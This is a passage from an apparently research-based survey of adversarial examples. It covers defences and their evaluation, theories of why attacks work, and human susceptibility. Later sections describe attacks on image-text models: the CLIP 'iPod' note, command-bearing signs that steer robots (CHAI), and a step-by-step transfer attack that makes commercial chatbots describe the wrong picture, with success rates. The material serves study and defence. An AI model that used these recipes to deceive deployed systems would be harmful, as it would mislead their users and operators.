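The protection is also strongest against the kind of change used in training. In results collected by *Adversarial Training* (2024), an ImageNet network classified 35.5% of images correctly when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel value, as in its training. With a limit on the Euclidean size of the change, it got 18.2% right, and with a limit on the sum of all changes, 3.9%. For Wang's largest network, the three figures are 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%, so scale helps here too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models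 remain vulnerable to shifts and rotations. This training also does not prepare a network for attacks such as the toaster sticker.

### Gains that disappeared

AutoAttack tests every model in the same way, so it can still miss weaknesses in a defence that hides its gradients. RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy measured for each model under any known attack, including attacks written for a particular defence. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training, shows why this second figure is needed. The table compares three networks before and after the addition, using RobustBench's separate lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 labels.

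| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier leader | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain became a small loss once an attacker used BPDA, which had been public since 2018. But Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

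A 2021 defence did even worse by this measure. It added a component based on differential equations to a network that scored 66.56%. The modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial images transferred from the original network helped lower that to 64.20%. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 near the bottom of the list score less than 2% under AutoAttack alone, although two of them appeared at major conferences.

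RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying, because attackers often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. The exclusion covers the modern successors of PixelDefend, which clean pictures with a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues report that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have weakened these too.

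*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation: training a small classifier on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model, without adversarial training. It reports much better resistance to attack than standard classifiers have, with 71–82% accuracy on unaltered images. When Huang's group tested a 2025 defence of this kind with EOT, its accuracy under attack dropped substantially, because randomness had made the defence look stronger than it was. With the random noise held fixed, the features still resisted small changes better than an ordinary network's, but they needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

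### A guarantee from noisy copies

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. Some of the broken defences used random noise to try to confuse the attacker, but randomised smoothing uses it to calculate that limit.

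The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then the answer can't change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

radius = (σ/2) · (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z(pA) is 1.28 and z(pB) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

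The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures largely overlap. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, she can lower z(pA) by at most d/σ and raise z(pB) by at most the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.64 could shift each by 1.28, bringing both to 0 and tying the two labels at 50%. Any shorter move leaves the original label ahead.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling, which gives the guarantee a small risk of error. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that pA is at least 93%, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to 1.9, but each picture then requires 100,000 runs of the network. More noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the picture. A σ of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, so the network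 has to learn from noisy pictures and usually becomes less accurate.

A radius of 0.64 also allows only small changes. If the change is spread evenly over Inception-v3's 268,203 inputs, each can move by about a third of a brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 picture, each can move by about 3 steps, compared with the 8 in RobustBench's test. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of Euclidean length 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a tiny sticker. It also doesn't cover the turtle, whose texture changes much of the picture by large amounts. Within the radius, the guarantee ensures that the classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong.

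Huang and colleagues note that certified defences also tend to do worse than adversarial training against the attacks people use in practice. One model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, certified by a different method for changes of up to 8/255, has a proven accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

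### A guarantee against stickers

Defending against a patch requires a different kind of proof, because a patch can change its pixels by any amount but covers only a small area. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one in 2020 that also uses voting. Their classifier receives one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, with the rest blanked out, and votes for a label. The band then shifts by one column, and this repeats until it has started at every column, wrapping round at the edge.

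Suppose the picture is 32 columns wide and each band has 4 columns, which gives 32 votes. A patch 5 columns wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, wherever the attacker puts it. At worst, the patch moves 8 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If "dog" has 25 votes and "cat" has 5, the patch can change the count to 17 and 13, and "dog" still wins. If the votes were 22 and 8, it could change them to 14 and 16, and "cat" would win.

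This calculation needs no random sampling and holds for any pattern in the patch. It would cover a toaster sticker that appears no wider than the patch size the defender planned for. However, the classifier has to recognise objects from narrow strips, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. A wider sticker, several stickers placed apart, or a painted turtle that fills most of the frame can touch too many bands.

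## The classifier trained on wrong labels: why such images work

If adversarial training makes a network less accurate by making it give up useful patterns, attacks may work by exploiting those same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on pictures with wrong labels. Two of them, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, had helped make the turtle.

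### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

The group call any number computed from a picture a feature, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change δ that her budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

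Suppose two measurements separate dogs (+1) from cats (−1). Measurement A averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. Because B varies little within each group, a classifier using B alone labels 98% of pictures correctly, compared with 84% using A alone. The best classifier combines them as A + 40B and gets 99% right.

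A typical dog image scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker lowers B by 0.15, the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier labels the image "cat". Lowering A by the same amount would leave the score at 4.85. B is therefore useful but not robust. A classifier that ignored B would resist this attack, but its accuracy would fall from 99% to 84%.

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not steer the network towards A. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of this kind, with two bell-shaped clouds of data, and showed that adversarial training makes the classifier treat B as more variable than it is, so it relies on B less.

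### A training set that looks mislabelled

To find out whether real pictures contain useful patterns like B, the group ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture, either at random or by moving one place along the list of ten labels. Moving along the list turns every deer into a "dog" and every bird into a "cat".
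3. Use projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the picture slightly, so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Save the changed picture with the new label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone.
6. Test the new network on untouched pictures with their true labels.

The change to each image was limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, or about two brightness steps per input value if spread evenly. The changed deer still looks like a deer, so a person would think the label "dog" was a mistake. The researchers also ran the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and turtles. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on untouched pictures.

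| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, labels moved one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet groups. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes in the ImageNet groups are dogs, so a network that favoured "dog" could score well.

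The 43.7% is the most surprising figure, because everything a person can see in that training set leads to the wrong answer. A network that learned what deer look like would call an unaltered deer a "dog". To label unaltered pictures correctly, the new network must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary pictures of dogs. If the perturbations had merely exploited accidents in the first network, learning them would not have helped the new one classify unaltered pictures.

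The new network also learned something from the visible content. When the researchers also moved the test labels one place along the list, its answers matched 16.2% of them. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. This time the new network got only 5.8% of the true labels right but 65.5% of the moved ones, so it had learned almost entirely from the visible content. This control is good evidence that the 43.7% accuracy depends on patterns that adversarial training discourages.

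### Removing the fragile patterns

The companion experiment tried to build a training set without such patterns. For each training picture, say a horse, the researchers picked another picture at random. They altered it until an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both pictures at its last layer before the scores, then labelled the altered picture "horse". Because the starting picture was random, whatever remained of it could not help predict the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

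As a control, the researchers rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's original test pictures. Attack budgets are measured in Euclidean distance.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
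| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures therefore gave a network considerable resistance to attack, although much less than adversarial training did. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the accuracy by at most two percentage points. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the one used to rebuild the pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode the old network's weights. The experiment shows that how vulnerable a network is after ordinary training depends on the data it learns from.

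### What the critics found

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both began as sceptics, wrote their own code for the wrong-label experiment and got it to work. No attempt to repeat the experiments failed. The dispute was mostly about what the results meant.

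Goh (2019) suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Shifting pictures of both animals towards "cat" gives values of 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages +0.1 for that label, and a network can learn from this. If every picture labelled "cat" is really a dog, the average is −0.9, and the network learns to associate the dog value of the feature with the label "cat".

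Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so robust features explain at least part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result.) After training on the moved-label set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so this objection doesn't apply to the 43.7%.

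Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as another model's mistakes or its answers on unrelated pictures. In his view, the new network just picks up what the old one had learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this is their own hypothesis. If a model labels a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green, a second model can learn from that mistake that green suggests "frog", but only if the first model's pattern helps identify frogs.

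The most damaging reply to the paper's title came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made images that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, still give the right label. Each step follows the gradient of

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

downhill, where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. If all the networks use a pattern, changing it raises the second term. The search therefore favours weaknesses peculiar to f.

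The table compares these images with ordinary PGD images when each pixel value can change by up to 8 brightness steps. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image the chosen wrong label. Nakkiran also repeated the experiment on both kinds of image with the labels moved one place.

| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's images |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
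| Fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on them: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: accuracy on moved labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels. Adversarial images can therefore exist without useful patterns. The PGD column also weakens one of Engstrom and Ilyas's arguments, that networks trained on their moved-label set learned more from the invisible patterns than from the visible ones. In Nakkiran's repeat, the network learned more from the visible patterns, though with a Euclidean budget it learned slightly more from the invisible ones (33.2% against 27.3%).

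Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He then trained a deep network on 10,000 pictures until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of only 0.01 per pixel reversed this network's answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was resistant, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

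In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing all the bugs would still leave the attacks that exploit useful patterns. That is a sound defence of the experiment, but the paper's title overstates the result.

### Is it the number of pixels?

Goodfellow's linear argument explains how tiny changes add up, but not which patterns a network's weights respond to. His argument fits the account based on useful patterns, since the classifier A + 40B is linear. But linearity can't be the whole explanation, because Ilyas and colleagues point out that less linear classifiers have not proved more resistant.

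Groups led by Justin Gilmer and Ali Shafahi gave a geometric explanation. They argued that, for certain kinds of high-dimensional data, any boundary between labels must pass close to a large share of the images. If so, no training method could make a classifier fully resistant to adversarial images on such data.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a related claim by Ford and others that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes under random noise must also have adversarial examples when there are many inputs.

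Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of Inception-v3's 268,203 input values, and the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary between correct and incorrect labels is roughly flat near the original picture, it lies about 2.33σ away. A typical noisy copy lies σ√268,203, or about 518σ, from the picture. The nearest mislabelled image is therefore more than 200 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy is, even though the network labels 99% of the copies correctly.

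This explains why a network can cope with heavy noise but fail under a tiny chosen change, but not why it makes mistakes under noise in the first place. Ilyas and colleagues also object that people have trained reasonably resistant classifiers on the standard datasets, so geometry can't account for all of the weakness in ordinary ones. Closeness to a boundary also doesn't explain how a network could learn to recognise real dogs from perturbed images of deer.

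Ludwig Schmidt and others attribute classifiers' vulnerability to a shortage of data. In their mathematical model, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a resistant one grows with the square root of the number of input values per picture. For CIFAR-10, that square root is about 55. Adding millions of generated pictures improves adversarial training, which fits this model. It also fits the explanation based on useful patterns, because a network prevented from using fragile patterns gets less information from each picture.

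### Texture and fine detail

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while image networks depend heavily on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet without the original textures and found that training networks on it made them more resistant to certain kinds of image corruption. If a network relies more on the pattern of a cat's fur than on the cat's outline, an attacker can change its answer without altering the outline.

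Comments by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer in the *Distill* discussion support part of this idea. They describe networks that learned to classify pictures from only the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. The patterns in the wrong-label experiment could plausibly lie in such detail. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because we can't take in patterns spread across a whole image.

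But a classifier that resists corruption may not resist an attacker, who looks for the worst change. Texture also can't explain Nakkiran's black and white pictures, which have no texture apart from random noise.

### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they can keep separate. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions. It can still represent 100 features if their directions overlap only slightly and few of the features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

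The overlaps cause interference. Suppose the direction for "rifle" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the rifle feature, which the network can learn to filter out. Raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5. An ordinary picture almost never activates so many at once, but an attacker can design one that does, and can use the same method at the next layer.

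Gorton and Lewis tested this by training 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was active. The networks with more overlapping features were generally easier to attack, except for a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in resistant ones.

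Nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that others had adversarially trained against image changes of different maximum sizes. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each layer's output from a small number of features, which should be harder if the layer packs in more features. The autoencoder rebuilt the outputs more accurately for the more resistant classifiers.

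The ResNet18 result doesn't distinguish Gorton and Lewis's explanation from that of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to pack, and the autoencoder's task should become easier for that reason alone. Gorton and Lewis's small networks provide decent support for their claim that superposition is at least one cause, but their suggestion that it might be the main one is still a conjecture.

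### What the accounts predict

Ilyas and colleagues predict transfer themselves. The other entries in the table are inferences from each account.

| Account | Transfer to another network | The turtle's texture |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile patterns | Common, since networks learn the same patterns from the same task | Contains weak but real signs of a rifle |
| Near-linear behaviour | Common if the networks learn similar weights | Works through many small changes of colour |
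| High-dimensional geometry | No reason to expect it | A wrong label is close to each view, but one texture need not work for all of them |
| Texture over shape | Weaker on networks that rely more on shape | Surface colouring outweighs the turtle's outline |
| Superposition | Depends on whether the networks pack features alike | May combine patterns that have nothing to do with rifles |

The evidence on transfer favours shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's images, which barely transfer and from which networks learn almost nothing, fall on the same trend line.

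It is harder to tell whether the turtle's texture contains real signs of a rifle. Its most common other wrong labels were also related to guns, as we'd expect if it did. But a classifier probably gives related labels similar scores, whatever causes those scores. The turtle's perturbation is also much larger than the ones in the wrong-label experiment, and it survives changes of light and angle that would destroy most fragile patterns. A direct test would be to train a new network on many such textures with their wrong labels, then see whether it recognises real rifles.

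*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* notes that images optimised to work across many views or networks tend to look more like their target to people. For example, Athalye's cat has details that look like parts of a computer, and Brown's patch looks a little like a toaster. If strong attacks have to use patterns that people also recognise, people should be slightly susceptible to them.

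### Do people share the weakness?

The 2018 experiment behind that paper tested 38 people. Each saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had computed the perturbations using ten networks, with an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They let each pixel change by up to 32 brightness steps, so the changes were visible.

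As a control, people also saw pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation distorted the pictures by the same amount but changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of them. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues give what appear to be the same results in more detail. They report a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in the error rate. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

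In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's label more often than chance, which loss of image quality alone wouldn't explain. With more time, people generally recognised the original object.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 steps. People saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The table shows how far their agreement with the networks exceeded 50%.

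| The two versions | People | Above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One made more like its true label, one made less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One altered towards a wrong label, one with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Each altered towards a different wrong label | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The comparison between two wrong labels is the most convincing, because people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question. If they had merely chosen the sharper or less distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one each time. The weakness is real in people, but much smaller than in networks. With a budget of only 2 steps, people in this test agreed with the networks 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the images agreed 85.3% of the time.

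Perturbations from different kinds of networks also affected people differently. Convolutional networks apply small filters to each part of a picture, while self-attention networks compare distant parts directly. The self-attention network in this study scored higher on a test of how much it relied on shape (46.9% against 41.7%), and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. When 396 people compared images from the two networks, they clearly judged the self-attention network's images to be more like the target label (d = 0.91). This fits the texture account, since people should respond more to changes that affect shape.

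Evidence from more conspicuous images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess a machine's label for television static, altered digits and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found this agreement weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection applies less to the small perturbations in the side-by-side tests, because both versions show the same object.

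All these images were made using artificial networks, so they were transfer attacks when shown to people. An attack that used the gradient of a person's answer might work much better, but nobody can compute that gradient. Yuan and colleagues came closest by training a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques, then using it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see.

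## The apple labelled an iPod: models that read images and text

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI, describes an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note stuck to it. CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, labelled the photograph "iPod". Anyone can copy this attack with a pen and paper, without gradients or access to the model.

### Why the note outweighs the apple

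CLIP, which has no fixed list of labels, consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. Training on captioned pictures from the web adjusted both networks so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions.

To label a picture, the user writes some candidate captions, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP picks the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's, measured by the cosine similarity:

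cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the apple caption and (0, 1) for the iPod caption. A picture of a plain apple might have the embedding (0.96, 0.28), which gives similarities of 0.96 and 0.28. If adding a note that says "iPod" moves the picture's embedding to (0.60, 0.80), the picture is now closer to the iPod caption, although its similarity to the apple caption is still 0.60.

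CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before the softmax step, so a narrow lead can give a label very high confidence. A lead of 0.05 over another label becomes odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1.

Written words probably influence the network so strongly because pictures on the web often contain words from their captions, as book covers and product boxes do. A network that can read those words will match more pictures to the right text. Goh's group found single units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

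People can read the note, whereas an optimised perturbation, which is found by following gradients, means little to them. The note works because CLIP has learned to read. The label isn't entirely wrong, since the word "iPod" is in the picture and neither candidate caption mentions both the fruit and the note. A chatbot that answers in sentences could describe both.

CHAI, a 2026 attack on robots and vehicles controlled by image-text models, uses signs with written commands, like those in the miniature-car test. The attack can work without any misperception, since a model that turns left because a sign says "turn left" has read the sign correctly but wrongly treated it as an instruction.

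### Changing one word of the caption

An attacker can also stop a model from matching a picture to its caption by changing both. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested this on CLIP and similar models, using 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions from the Flickr30k collection. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 steps on the 256-step scale and replace one word per caption. An attack succeeded if a correct caption ranked first for a picture before the attack but not after.

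The table shows attacks made on a surrogate called ALBEF and tested on a version of CLIP.

| What the attack changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picture only, with projected gradient descent | 8.3% |
| Caption only | 29.2% |
| Both, one after the other | 29.8% |
| Both, with Ren's method | 52.5% |

The older combined attack could change the picture only very slightly, so nearly all of its effect came from the replaced word. These rates also overstate how often the model was wrong, because the attacker could choose a word with a different meaning. If "dog" becomes "cat", the caption no longer fits the photograph, and the model should rank it lower.

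Ren and colleagues hide each word of the caption in turn, measure how far the remaining text is from the picture's embedding, and replace the word whose absence makes the biggest difference. Before altering the picture, they also drop the word least related to it. In their example, "a dog plays with a ball under the guidance of owner", the owner may not be in the photograph, so pushing the picture away from "owner" would waste part of the budget.

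Many earlier attacks finish by changing the caption a second time. Leaving out this step raised one older attack's success rate on CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%. The step had pushed the picture and caption further apart on the surrogate model, but evidently by exploiting quirks of that model.

Adversarial training didn't help here. The same older attack succeeded 58.0% and 41.6% of the time on two adversarially trained image-text models, compared with 32.4% on ordinary CLIP. This may be because such training usually protects models against altered pictures, while this attack alters the caption.

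### Ordinary classifiers as surrogates

Chatbots that accept images typically pass them through an image encoder similar to CLIP's and feed the result to a language model. The makers of commercial chatbots don't publish their encoders' weights, so an attacker has to design the image using surrogate models and hope it also fools the chatbot.

In 2025, Niu and colleagues tried this with three ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, including Inception-v3. The attack was untargeted and had a budget of 16 steps. Five chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly classified an average of 79.2% of the unaltered pictures. An older method that follows a running average of past gradients lowered this only to 74.7%, which makes the chatbots look robust.

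But the group's own gradient-averaging method lowered it to 47.5% with the same surrogates and budget. GPT-4o fell from 77.1% to 43.1% and the Claude model from 68.3% to 40.0%. The drop under the older method was therefore small because the attack was weak.

### Moving the embedding towards another picture

A targeted attack on a chatbot can't aim at a label, because the chatbot has no list of them. The attacker chooses a target picture instead, say of elephants, and tries to get the chatbot to describe elephants when she shows it a pizza. The usual method works as follows:

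1. Take random crops of the pizza picture and the elephant picture.
2. Pass them through several open encoders, such as different versions of CLIP.
3. Compute how far apart the two embeddings are on each encoder, and average the results.
4. Change each pixel value of the pizza picture by one brightness step in the direction that brings the embeddings closer.
5. Bring any value that has moved more than 16 steps back within the budget, and repeat about 300 times with new crops.
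6. Submit the finished picture to the closed chatbot and ask for a description.

For N encoders, the quantity to minimise is

L = 1 − (1/N) · Σ cos(fₙ(x′), fₙ(target))

where fₙ(x′) is the embedding that encoder n gives the altered picture. If three encoders give similarities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, L is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The crops work much like the random views behind the turtle.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) added three refinements. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target picture, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, and brings in finer detail in two later stages. It also matches the encoders' middle layers, choosing those whose gradients point in much the same direction as the gradient for the final embeddings. Within those layers, it compares only the 60%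 of image regions that already match best, because the objects in the two pictures, such as a pizza in one and elephants in the other, won't be in the same places.

The middle layers mattered most. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, leaving them out cut the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%, while leaving out the coarse-to-fine stages cut it only to 68%.

The attack's success also depends on which encoders it uses. Wang and colleagues took M-Attack, a 2025 method that used three CLIP encoders, and added two encoders of other kinds, one of them from the small open model InternVL3-1B. The success rate rose by 7 to 12 percentage points on five of six open chatbots. It rose by 23 points on the sixth, InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B. Makers of closed chatbots may gain some protection by using an encoder that isn't closely related to any open one.

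### Results on six commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of pictures with a limit of 16 steps. Each chatbot described the altered picture and the target picture in one sentence of at most 20 words. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeded if the score was above 0.5. On the scale they gave this model, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.7 to 0.8 means the core meaning agrees.

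| Chatbot | M-Attack, above 0.5 | Wang's method, above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% | 73.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% | 31.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% | 41.9% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% | 49.6% | 9.5% |

A threshold of 0.5 seems reasonable for a wrong-object test because it requires the same subject. The last column is probably too strict, since two good descriptions of one picture may differ in wording and detail.

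The newer GPT and Gemini models were harder to fool than the older ones, but Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6.

The attack works poorly when the target picture is full of small text or the original has strong black and white patterns. Pixel changes evidently aren't a good way to add writing to a picture, whereas the note on the apple adds it directly.

### What counts as the wrong object

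*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported success rates of 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also used a budget of 16 steps, but with 100 pairs of pictures and a similarity threshold of only 0.3. On the scale Wang's group used, 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme but different descriptions. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates drop to 69%, 59% and 31%.

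Some of the successes are unmistakable, such as when all three chatbots described an altered panda as a dog and an altered pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Others are vaguer. For example, when the original was a waterbird and the target was a pair of scissors, the descriptions moved towards metallic or scissor-like features.

The researchers also gave each target three keywords. GPT-5's descriptions mentioned or implied at least one of them in 91% of cases, at least two in 39% and all three in 22%. The chatbots usually stopped describing the original, but their descriptions often matched the target only roughly.

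To check the automatic judge, GPT-4o, three people rated 300 answers without knowing its verdicts. By majority vote, they accepted 77.7% of the attacks as successful, while the judge accepted 79.3%. This is good evidence that the lenient threshold reflects what people would accept as a match.

The 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is close to the 69.2% that Wang's group found for Claude 4.6 only because the thresholds differ. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates are 31% and 69.2%, respectively. The results for M-Attack are even harder to reconcile. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% on Claude at the lenient threshold, while Wang's group report 44.2% at the stricter one.

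The 9% comes from only 100 pairs, so the true value could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, but even that range is too narrow for chance to explain the gap. The two groups used different encoders and prompts, and Wang's group call their model only "Claude 4.6", so it may not have been Sonnet. A success rate for a commercial chatbot apparently depends so much on such choices that results from different papers can't be used to rank the companies.

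GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude 4.7 are among the most recent models in these tests. Neither paper covers the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since announced.

### Finding the regions that matter

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that an attack wastes part of its budget if it changes regions that matter to the surrogates but not to the chatbot. To find the regions that matter to the chatbot, they cover a small part of the original picture with a grey square and send the chatbot three requests: one for a neutral description, one to test whether it reports the target object, and one suggesting that the target is there. They repeat this for 40 squares and request one description of the uncovered picture, for a total of 121 queries.

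Each region then gets a score:

u = 0.40D + 0.25C + 0.20I + 0.15S

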